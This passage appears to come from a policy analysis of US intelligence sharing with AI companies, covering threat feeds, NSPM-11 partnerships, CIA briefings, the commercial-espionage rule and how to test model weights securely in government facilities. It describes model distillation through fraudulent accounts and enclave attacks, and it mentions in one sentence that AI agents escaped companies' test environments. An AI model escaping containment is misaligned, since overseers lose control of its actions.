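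A more basic objection is that the measure treats all attacks as equally serious. Foreign states probably save their best methods for their most valuable targets, and those methods are the ones that vendors are least likely to know. A low count could therefore hide most of the benefit. If each of the two cases that only NSA data caught would have done *k* times as much damage as the average of the other 50, their share of the damage prevented would be:

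2*k* ÷ (2*k* + 50)

If *k* is 1, the share is 4 percent, as before. If *k* is 25, the share is half, and if *k* is 100, it is 80 percent. We can't estimate *k* from the number of detections. Someone would have to find out what the two attackers were after and how far they would have got.

In Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD*, the head of US Cyber Command responded to criticism of the pilot by acknowledging some initial shortcomings but saying that companies do not always see attempts against them. That is plausible, and the pilot's two extra detections are examples. But an agency could defend any program by saying that its rare successes are very important. The NSA could answer this objection by having cleared outsiders assess the severity of the cases detected only with its data, and then publishing the totals.

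### Larger programs, less evidence

The pilot grew into Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, in which cleared providers use classified indicators to protect their customers. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviewed the program in *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) and found 40 organizations taking part, from only three of the 16 industries the government counts as critical infrastructure. Another 22 had signed agreements to become providers or to use the data on their own networks, but most lacked the required security. Vetting could take eight months, and only two providers were operating.

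The providers received 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One of them told the inspectors that some indicators were redundant and that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere. Government analysts reviewed every indicator by hand but could not check whether it was accurate or unique to the program, so DHS could not measure how much value the classified indicators added.

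Sedenberg and Dempsey view the program more favorably. They write that it accepted a narrow reach in exchange for much better information. At the time of their study, still only four companies received the information, but they served many customers. The provider's complaint is one firm's view from the program's early days, so the quality may have improved since. Neither account gives the number of attacks that only the classified indicators stopped.

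In the energy industry, companies send data to the government first. Under the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), electric utilities place sensors at the edge of their networks and send data about their traffic to the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Analysts there compare the data with government intelligence, some of it classified, and send back warnings. The department has said that the participating utilities serve about three-quarters of electricity customers in the continental United States.

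CRISP's reach is impressive, but we cannot infer from it how many of the warnings depended on classified intelligence. The analysts are well placed to find out, because they can see both the intelligence and the traffic. An AI company that joined a similar program would have to send a government laboratory information about its traffic, and that information might include its customers' activity.

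The government's Automated Indicator Sharing feed shows that the volume of information shared is a poor measure of its value. Because the feed is unclassified, it cannot show what classified intelligence adds. The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participating organizations | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
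|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Much of the collapse occurred because one federal agency, which had shared about 9 million indicators, left the program in 2022. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants. The feed costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant.

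The inspectors asked 135 participants for their opinions, but only ten replied, all private organizations. The private participants they interviewed found the feed useful and effective. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and those who had already left had presumably found it less useful. An earlier review of 2019 and 2020, when participation was near its peak, found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

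Several inspectors general were more positive, judging in a joint report that the sharing of cyber threat information had improved in 2021 and 2022, according to MeriTalk. The automated feed lost most of its volume in those years, so the improvement must have been in something else, such as other channels or easier access.

Companies have long complained about the usefulness of the threat information they get from the government. In a 2010 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, nearly all private-sector respondents expected timely and actionable warnings, but fewer than a third said they were getting them to a great or moderate extent. Eight years later, Sedenberg and Dempsey found that what the government shared was still outdated or otherwise hard to act on. They thought the most effective exchanges might be informal ones between officials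 and company staff who knew each other.

The NSA offers defense contractors a service that blocks connections to malicious web addresses. According to the NSA, it handles 70 million lookups a day and has blocked billions of malicious ones. Nobody can tell how much the agency's classified intelligence contributes unless they know how many of these addresses were already on commercial blocklists. NSA analysts also study the lookups to learn how foreign states are targeting contractors.

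### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies' situation is closest to that of defense contractors when the threat is an ordinary break-in, because spies who want a model's weights can use the same stolen passwords and malicious files that they use against a maker of fighter jets. Google and Microsoft have large threat intelligence teams and probably already have most of the NSA's signatures, as the contractors did in 2011. A younger AI company might gain more, but it could get much of the benefit by paying a good vendor, without waiting for clearances.

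Misuse of the models is different because the companies hold most of the evidence. A defense contractor's carrier could scan traffic for a known piece of malicious code, but a customer who wants help with a pathogen may type a question that looks like a student's. An agency could often help most by identifying the customer. If the NSA knows that a research institute is a front for a weapons program and tells the company, the company can review the institute's account, even if every question in it looked innocent.

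Secrets about a state's intentions or about weapons also tend to stay useful longer than signatures. Hackers can switch servers or change a file's fingerprint by altering a few characters of code. A foreign service that has decided to steal a company's weights may keep trying for years, even if it drops Larkfield and cancels the meeting in Lisbon. Knowledge of weapons design can stay useful for decades, because the physics and chemistry do not change. The poor record of indicator feeds is therefore weak evidence against briefings on these subjects, and no evidence for them. The programs of the past 15 years mostly did not test such briefings.

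A company could test the value of classified weapons knowledge directly by building two versions of a filter for dangerous biology questions, one based on published science and one that also drew on classified advice. Anthropic and the NNSA have worked together in a similar way on a filter for nuclear questions. Cleared testers would put the same questions to both versions. If the ordinary filter blocked 150 of 200 dangerous questions and the other blocked the same 150 plus 30 more, the classified advice would account for 30 of the 180 blocked questions, or 17 percent. The testers would also have to count the harmless questions that each version blocked, since a filter that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

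A filter based on classified intelligence might reveal part of that intelligence. A foreign scientist could ask hundreds of similar questions, note which ones the model refused, and work out which step in making a weapon most worried the government. Agencies face the same problem when they share a hacker's internet address, but a company can stop blocking an address after a week, while a filter has to stay in place as long as the model is available.

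The argument about rare, severe cases is stronger for AI companies than for most others, because a company can cancel a stolen password but not a stolen copy of a model's weights. One classified warning that prevented a theft of weights might justify years of briefings that otherwise told the company nothing new. The argument supports sharing a few specific warnings quickly with the people who can act on them, but it does little to justify another large feed. Meserole likewise urged Congress to favor meaningful signals over volume.

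## What are US spy agencies sharing with AI companies now?

In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the security memorandum of June 5, 2026, President Trump gave four officials 120 days to form partnerships with AI companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The officials were the secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, who was to work through the agency's AI Security Center. The partners must be "willing private-sector companies", so a developer can refuse. The only threat mentioned in the section is "malicious distillation attacks", which copy a model through its outputs.

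The White House lists the kinds of help that the partnerships may include:

- Threat intelligence, such as a tear line about Larkfield.
- Joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team could set up its own fake recruiting firm and count how many engineers run the coding test.
- Help with vetting staff. A company can call an applicant's references, but only a government can check the name against intelligence files.
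- Joint security research that companies could not do alone.
- Better physical and digital security for data centers.
- Technical support like the support that defense contractors get, which includes the NSA's service for blocking malicious web addresses.

All of this help is optional, so an agency could form a partnership without sharing any intelligence. The memorandum does not relax the rules on clearances. The section leaves out the FBI, which would probably investigate a case like Larkfield, and the departments that contain CISA and CAISI. They can still work with AI companies, but Trump did not give them this deadline.

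In the memorandum, Trump also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, for instance by keeping the ability to switch off a model that soldiers depend on. Agency heads may make exceptions for up to a year for permitted reasons, including threat intelligence sharing. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon could therefore lose most of its government business and still receive warnings about spies.

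The 120 days ended on October 3. Trump did not require the agencies to name their partners or publish what they provide, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they met the deadline. The clearest sign that they are working with companies came on December 8, when the NSA said it was collaborating with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The passages Lotz quotes do not name any labs or mention classified briefings.

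### Military briefings and former spies

Before NSPM-11, the Pentagon had already arranged to brief AI companies. In July 2025, its AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept (2026) later obtained documents for four Pentagon agreements with AI companies, probably these contracts. All four have an "information sharing" provision. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models and advice on its AI strategy. In return, they may receive test data for military uses and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats".

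These briefings are meant to inform how the companies develop and release their technology, so they could affect products that the public uses. For instance, if officers told a company that a foreign army was using chatbots to plan drone attacks, the company might tighten its safeguards for every customer. The agreements permit such briefings but do not show that any took place.

Companies also get help by hiring former agency staff. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former officers must still keep the secrets they learned, but they know how spies choose and approach their targets. A former CIA officer on the security team might have found Larkfield's job offers suspicious without the NSA's help.

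### The distillation advisory of September 2026

On September 8, 95 days after Trump signed NSPM-11, three US security agencies issued a public advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The advisory is the most visible case so far of the government publishing its assessment of a threat to AI companies instead of briefing a few of them privately.

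The accused companies could read the advisory too, so the agencies had to leave out anything that would expose an informant or an intercepted conversation. That would include any secret evidence that Chinese officials ordered the copying.

It is unclear how much of the advisory was new to the leading companies. Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of the same thing in February, along with a third Chinese company, MiniMax. It said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic had traced them through internet addresses, account data and tips from other companies. A spy agency could add what happened afterwards in China, such as which models the companies trained on the stolen answers and how much those models improved.

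People disagree about how much distillation has helped China. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is a common technique and is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice.

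### Did the NSA ask companies to stop research on code-breaking?

In the most important exchange made public so far, the companies seem to have shared more information with the government than they received. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The private discussions began in the summer.

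According to VandeHei, the Trump administration then asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. The NSA also publicly urged organizations to move to stronger encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

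Three days later, the NSA responded in the statement that Lotz reported that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. VandeHei attributes the request to the administration, so it may have come from another office. An agency could also ask for a pause in one risky line of research and still believe that it was not slowing technology.

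VandeHei's other claims are harder to reconcile with the statement. He writes that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he says resembles a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or his sources. The claim is plausible because the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 in June, but that is only one known case.

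If the request was real, the companies needed to know how likely a theft was. A pause makes sense if the NSA has seen a foreign intelligence service looking for these particular results, but much less sense if its worry is only general. An agency could show a cleared executive the evidence in an afternoon. Without that evidence, the company would have to trust an agency that both makes and breaks codes and might prefer certain weaknesses to stay unknown. The NSA's public push for stronger encryption counts against that suspicion, since stronger encryption also makes its foreign targets' communications harder to read.

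### The CIA's briefings on China

On December 8, the Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing "some top-secret intelligence and analysis" with leading American AI companies. The briefings cover China's AI work, according to the story's opening, as quoted by Political Wire. The Post called the sharing a significant shift in practice, meant to help the companies keep their lead over China.

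RT (2026), a Russian state news outlet, summarizes the Post's report at greater length. The Post's sources named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as participants, but the newspaper could not confirm which companies were taking part or how detailed the intelligence was. The CIA had reportedly set up an internal unit for this work. The Post also described the briefings as part of the administration's wider campaign of economic warfare, which already involved the Pentagon. RT has an interest in stories about American spies helping American business, but it attributes these details to the Post, and they fit the passages that Political Wire quotes.

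In NSPM-11, Trump tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American security, including "economic security" and "strategic competitiveness". That gives the CIA a clear reason to study Chinese developers. The same paragraph provides for sharing the findings with allies but does not mention companies. Section 4(c) provides for sharing with companies, but its purpose is to help them secure their technology. Neither passage clearly covers telling OpenAI about a Chinese rival's progress.

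### The rule against commercial espionage

The long-standing policy against giving foreign trade secrets to American firms does not stop the agencies from spying on foreign companies. In 2000 James Woolsey, a former CIA director, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the United States had spied on European firms because they paid bribes to win contracts abroad. He wrote that when the United States caught a firm doing this, it complained to the government whose officials were taking the bribes and said nothing to the American companies competing for the contract.

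*The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), an essay that calls for the United States to drop its policy against spying for American companies, gives three reasons the policy once made sense. American governments preferred to stay out of private markets, and giving secrets to chosen firms would distort competition. Most inventions that mattered to national security came from government programs. The United States also led in so many technologies that it had more to lose than to gain if every country spied for its own companies.

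The policy became a written presidential rule after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013 showing that the agency had spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company. In January 2014, President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 on signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). It lets agencies collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners, not to help American companies compete. A footnote allows some economic uses, such as catching companies that violate sanctions.

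Obama then tried to get other countries to accept the same limit. In September 2015, he and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The G20 countries endorsed a similar principle two months later.

In October 2022, President Biden restated the rule almost word for word in Executive Order 14086 and revoked most of the 2014 directive the same day. The 2022 order is therefore the current source for the rule. It was still in force in September 2025, when a European Union court upheld an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States that relies on the order's safeguards. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 does not mention the order, and the Post still described the policy as mandatory that December.

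Trump could have made a secret exception. In 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president may depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues.

### Do the CIA's briefings break it?

On a strict reading, the CIA may not have broken the written rule. The 2022 order governs how agencies collect signals intelligence, so it does not cover a report from an informant inside a Chinese AI company. It also depends on why agencies collect the intelligence. If the NSA intercepted a company's plans for a good security reason, and the CIA later passed them to Google, lawyers could argue that nobody collected them to help Google.

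But the older policy was broader than the text. In September 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said that the agencies did not steal foreign companies' trade secrets for American companies or give American companies intelligence to make them more competitive. He made no exception for informants. The CIA's briefings would be hard to reconcile with his statement if they include anything a company could use against a competitor.

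Without knowing what the CIA tells the companies, we can only sort the possibilities. The examples below are invented.

| What the CIA tells an American AI company | What the company could do with it | How it fits the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese spies plan to bribe one of its engineers | Protect its weights | A warning, which the policy allows |
| A Chinese model can now find flaws in power-grid software | Help utilities prepare, and reconsider its own safety plans | Mainly a security matter |
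| A Chinese developer is a year behind on its next model | Decide how fast to move and how much to spend | Useful for both security and business |
| A Chinese developer will halve its prices in March | Cut its own prices first | Commercial advantage |
| A Chinese developer has a training method that needs half as many chips | Copy the method | A trade secret, the clearest breach |

Officials could defend any of these as a matter of national security, because Chinese and American models compete for military uses as well as for customers. That makes the third case, a general estimate of how far a rival lags behind, the hardest to judge. The Post describes briefings on China's AI work as meant to preserve the American lead, and they could fit either that case or the last one.

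The training method could create a legal problem for the companies. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to knowingly receive a stolen trade secret, intending to profit from it at the owner's expense. The act exempts lawful government activity, but it does not clearly protect a company that uses the secret. A careful lawyer might therefore advise engineers not to attend the briefing.

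### Should the United States drop the rule?

*The Case for Economic Espionage* says the old reasons for restraint no longer hold, because American national security increasingly depends on technology from private companies. The Pentagon, for example, puts commercial AI models on its classified networks because it can't order a frontier model from a government laboratory. In the 1960s, if the CIA learned that a Soviet weapons laboratory had made a breakthrough, it could tell American government scientists. Today, the people who most need to know about a Chinese AI breakthrough may work at Anthropic or Google.

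China's conduct also weakens the case for restraint. The essay cites 224 recorded cases of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half aimed at commercial technology. If China spies for its companies whatever Washington does, the United States gains little by holding back. But restraint may still have some effect, since without it China could spy more than it does now and other countries could join in.

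A company might also use intelligence about China to be more careful. If it learned that a Chinese rival was a year behind rather than a month, it could finish safety tests that it might otherwise cut short. But the CIA might overestimate China's progress, as American intelligence overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles in the late 1950s. If five companies hurried because of the same mistaken briefing, outside researchers would have difficulty correcting the mistake because they could not see the briefing.

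Favoritism is a problem even if the intelligence is accurate. The five companies the Post's sources named are already among the richest in AI, and a secret briefing would give them information that smaller American developers could not buy. It could also help them politically. An executive who had heard the CIA's view of China could tell Congress that new safety rules would be dangerous, then decline to give the evidence because it is classified.

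China could retaliate by restricting American firms that manufacture or sell there, or by giving its own developers more of what its spies collect. Allies have reasons to object too. A French AI company would probably assume that the CIA might treat it like a Chinese one, and European governments might keep American models out of sensitive work. Formally repealing the 2022 order would also put the European data agreement at risk, which would affect thousands of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

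The United States would also lose credibility when it condemned Chinese economic espionage, as it did repeatedly in 2026. At a congressional hearing in June, witnesses said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The distillation advisory followed in September. American officials have argued since 2014 that all states spy for their own security, but stealing to benefit companies is different. China never fully accepted this distinction, and it can now cite the CIA's briefings as proof that Washington does not observe it either.

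There is therefore a strong case for sharing warnings about spies and dangerous abilities, but a weak one for sharing prices and training methods. A general estimate of China's progress is easier to defend sharing if every American developer can get it, and an unclassified version would let outside experts check it for mistakes. The CIA could release the estimate as a tear line, a version that leaves out its sources, since most companies don't need to know those to decide how fast to move.

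## How would a model be tested inside a secure government facility?

In August 2026 a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Access can mean anything from a login to a copy of the model's weights.

Suppose the company that Larkfield targeted has finished the model the spies were after. The model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and the company plans to release it in two months. The Energy Department wants to ask it 200 questions about nuclear weapons, and 50 of those questions contain secrets. The department could use the company's servers, copy the weights onto isolated government machines, or take its questions to the company's premises. It could also use a sealed enclave, a protected area of a computer where the model answers the questions and neither side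 can see the other's secrets.

| Set-up | Who could steal the weights | Who could learn the secret questions | How close the test is to the product | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's servers | Whoever could before, plus anyone who steals a tester's login and copies the model through its answers | Company staff, and anyone who has broken into the company's systems | Very close, since it can be the same service | Low |
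| Isolated government machines | Government staff and contractors, and any spies among them | Government staff, and any company engineers who help | Same weights, but often without the product's filters and tools | High: chips, a secure building, guarded transport |
| Company premises | Company insiders, and possibly the visitors | Company staff who run the machines | Close, because the company's own engineers set it up | High: an accredited room and separate machines |
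| Sealed enclave | Someone who defeats the chip's protection or finds a flaw in the software | The same | Close for a small model, unproven for the largest | Little extra computing, but a lot of legal work and code review |

Querying the company's servers is the easiest way to test what customers will use, including the filters. But officials could not send the 50 secret questions this way, and even unclassified questions lose their value if they end up in training data, because a later model may have learned the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A company can promise not to keep records of the questions, but officials would have to trust it. They also cannot be sure that the model answering them is the one the company will release.

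*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three levels of access for testers. Black-box access lets them see only the model's answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's inner workings or train it further. White-box access gives them everything, including the weights. The framework covers independent testers but not government regulators, though a thief could exploit either in much the same way.

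Officials with a copy of the weights can remove the model's safeguards to find out what a thief could do with it. Holding the weights also makes these officials a new target for thieves. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, as Hurel and colleagues recount. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes enclaves, warns that ordinary cloud security often leaves weights exposed to the machines' administrators. A government computer center also has administrators, so weights stored there could face the same risk.

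Testing on company premises keeps the model's weights in the building, but the company needs a facility clearance and an accredited room. Machines that have processed secret questions cannot go straight back to serving customers. The company's engineers can fix configuration errors that would make the model score too low, but only cleared engineers could help with the 50 secret questions.

Both sides could instead give their secrets to a third party, an option that *TRUCE* (2024) compares with an enclave. That would avoid most of the technical difficulty, but an insider there could steal both the weights and the questions.

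### How a sealed enclave works

An enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it, so the machine's owner cannot read that memory, even by removing the memory chips.

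The company and the officials also need to know what the software will do with their secrets. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes that layer's hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs these hashes, and both sides compare them with the hashes of software they have already inspected. They send nothing unless the hashes match.

Trask and colleagues compare this to two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that takes both balances, names the richer person and deletes everything. An AI test is harder because each side may want to hide some of its code as well as its data. Trask and colleagues would let hidden code use only approved basic operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that cannot send anything out of the enclave.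 Officials would not see how the company had combined these operations, but they would know that the code could not leak their questions.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, software that manages the process. One side starts the enclave, and both check the signed hashes. Each side then uploads its material and reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out. The test runs only after both approve, and the results go to whichever side they agreed on. The side that started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

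A 2024 pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic used GPT-2, by then a five-year-old model, and only five rows of biology data. For a more realistic test in 2026, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, which ran on one Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, an independent auditing institute, supplied unused questions from a safety benchmark and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing required. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

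An enclave should be safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together against its users. But in this test, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model, and was not supposed to see the questions. Google's services signed and verified the report on the software, and some of its code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect everything. AVERI accepted these conditions, though it still had to trust Google, but less than if it had sent its questions to the ordinary service.

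Enclaves also offer less protection against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses such access and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. An enclave in a government building would therefore protect the company's weights much better from a curious administrator than from the NSA.

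Classified information has to stay on approved systems even when encrypted, so an enclave in an ordinary commercial data center could not run the 50 secret questions. An enclave inside a secure government facility might be the best compromise, because the building would protect the questions and the enclave would partly protect the weights from government staff. CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to study tests in which models, data or questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026).

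### One test on government premises

If a company agreed to let the Energy Department copy its model's weights onto isolated machines, the two would first sign an agreement specifying which version the department would receive, who could handle it and when the test must end. The agreement would also cover whether officials could train the model further and what they would tell the company afterwards. The company would want the department to promise not to use the model for other work.

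The company then delivers the weights. A trillion parameters fit on a single portable disk, so the company can send them by courier and keep them off the internet. When OpenAI gave its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025, a company representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The company could also encrypt the disk and send the key separately, so a thief would need both.

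The department computes a hash of the files and compares it with the company's. A match shows that nobody changed the files on the way, but not that the company will release this same model. Officials could check that by asking their copy and the public service the same harmless questions, although small differences in software can change the answers. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes a stronger check, in which an enclave publishes signed test results so that users can verify that they are using the model that passed. The prototype worked with the open-weight model Llama 3.1.

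Before loading the model, technicians check its files for malicious code, which some file formats for weights can hide. They then run the model on machines with no outside connection. This isolation also protects everyone else from the model. AI agents escaped companies' own test environments in 2026, as Yildirim (2026) recounts in *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*. But isolation makes the test less realistic. If the product normally searches the web or downloads software, officials must build copies of the websites it needs, or the model may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

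The testers start with the 150 unclassified questions and compare the results with the company's own, because a surprisingly low score may mean that they have set up the model wrongly. Then they ask the 50 secret ones. They ask every question many times, since a model's answers vary. If it has a 10 percent chance of giving a dangerous answer on each try, asking once will probably miss it. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer in 20 independent tries is:

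1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

Asking 200 questions 20 times each produces 4,000 answers. If a weapons expert takes ten minutes to judge each one, two experts working full time would need more than eight weeks, which is nearly all the time before the release. Another model could sort the answers first, but it would have to run on the secure machines too.

The department should keep two logs. The test log contains the questions and answers, so the company cannot see all of it. The access log records who opened the weight files and how much data left the machine, and the department could share it with the company's cleared security chief. Anthropic has suggested limiting how fast data can leave servers that hold unencrypted weights. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, while an ordinary text answer would take a fraction of a second.

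By the end of the test, the disks will have held both the company's model weights and the government's secrets. Neither side will want the other to keep the disks, so the simplest solution is to shred them in front of witnesses from both sides. The access log still matters because shredding the disks cannot prove that nobody copied the data earlier.

Finally, an official trained in classification reviews the results. The score on the 150 ordinary questions might be unclassified. The list of secret questions the model answered correctly would almost certainly be classified, because it would reveal both the questions and the right answers. The company might receive only an unclassified sentence advising it to strengthen its filters for questions about one stage of making a weapon. Its uncleared engineers would have to fix the problem without seeing an example, and they could not check whether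 the experts had judged the answers correctly.

### When a company's own findings become secret

The 2009 classification order does not cover a company's own information. So if a company tests its model on cyberattacks using its own staff, money and questions, the results stay unclassified, even if they are alarming. Export controls may still limit who can see them.

Test results can become classified if the company runs the tests under a government contract or uses secrets that officials have shared with it. For example, if a cleared engineer reads a secret test question and writes a memo on why the model answered it, the memo is classified to the extent that it reveals the secret, even though a company employee wrote it about the company's product. Similarly, if officials train their copy of the model on classified data, they will probably have to treat the new weights as classified and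 cannot give them back to an uncleared company.

A contractor or grant holder who discovers something that seems to need classification is supposed to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The order contains no such requirement for a company with no official tie to the government.

The Atomic Energy Act defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on making the material for them, except what the government has declassified. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, so lawyers sometimes call such data "born secret". If an employee got the company's model to describe an undisclosed part of a working bomb, the answer could be restricted data as soon as it appeared on the screen, even if the model had learned only from public sources.

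The courts have never settled how broadly this rule applies. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the rule violated freedom of speech.

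The rule makes it risky for a company to test its own model's nuclear knowledge thoroughly. A tester without a clearance might create a secret and then break the law by sharing it. The tester also might not recognize a correct answer, because the government does not publish the facts needed to check it. A secure government facility is therefore nearly necessary for nuclear weapons testing, while a company can do much of the biology and hacking testing itself, with government help on the most sensitive questions.

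### How many chips does a test need?

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The minimum number of chips is:

parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip, rounded up

The H100 chips in the Gemini test have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the company's trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so the department needs at least 13 chips to hold it. At two bytes per parameter, which stores each number more precisely, it needs 25. The testers should use the same precision as the product, since rounding can change a model's answers.

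For comparison, the Federal AI Sandbox, run by the nonprofit MITRE, has 248 H100s (MITRE, 2026). That is enough memory for 19 copies of the model at one byte per parameter, or nine at two bytes.

The 13 chips needed to hold the weights leave almost no memory for running the model. As it works, a model also stores data about the text it has read so far. If this takes 0.4 megabytes for each token (a word or part of a word), a short question needs very little memory. An agent that spends hours trying to break into a practice network might read and write 200,000 tokens, which would take 80 gigabytes, the memory of a whole chip. Running 100 such agents at once would take about 100 more chips. The amount of memory per token varies widely between models, and some compress this data a lot.

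Running the agents one at a time would take the department too long. If it has 200 hacking tasks, tries each ten times and lets each attempt run for five hours, the test takes 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. Running 100 agents at once would cut that to a little over four days, if they all run at the same speed. The department would need other computers for the networks that the agents attack.

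Further training takes more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for this model. That would fill the memory of 200 H100s before counting working memory, so MITRE's sandbox could barely manage it. Methods that need less memory train only a small set of added parameters, but tests using them may not reveal everything a well-equipped thief could do.

MITRE's supercomputer cost $20 million, according to a Boston Globe headline that MITRE links to, or about $81,000 per chip including storage and networking. At that rate, the 113 chips for the agent test would cost about $9 million, not counting a secure building. A government can easily afford this for one model, but keeping enough chips ready for several companies is harder, especially as new models outgrow old hardware.

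### Facilities in use and planned

MITRE's sandbox in Ashburn, Virginia, has the computing power for serious tests, but its main purpose is to help federal agencies build their own AI tools. Its uses include forecasting the weather, simplifying government benefits and analyzing images. MITRE is approved to handle sensitive information there only if it is unclassified, so the Energy Department could ask a model its 150 unclassified questions in the sandbox, but not its 50 secret ones.

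Los Alamos is better suited to classified work because its Venado supercomputer, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, has been on a classified network since 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories use OpenAI's o3 there for national security research, such as studying how plutonium ages. Los Alamos has also worked with OpenAI on assessing its models, but it installed o3 on Venado for research, not to test whether the model was safe to release. Still, this shows that a leading company will put its model's weights in a secure government facility under guard.

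Isolation also has drawbacks. Moving Venado to the classified network cut off several unclassified research projects, which is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, Vox reported. A copy of a model on an isolated network also goes out of date unless the company keeps delivering new versions. A facility that tests models before release would need a new delivery for each test.

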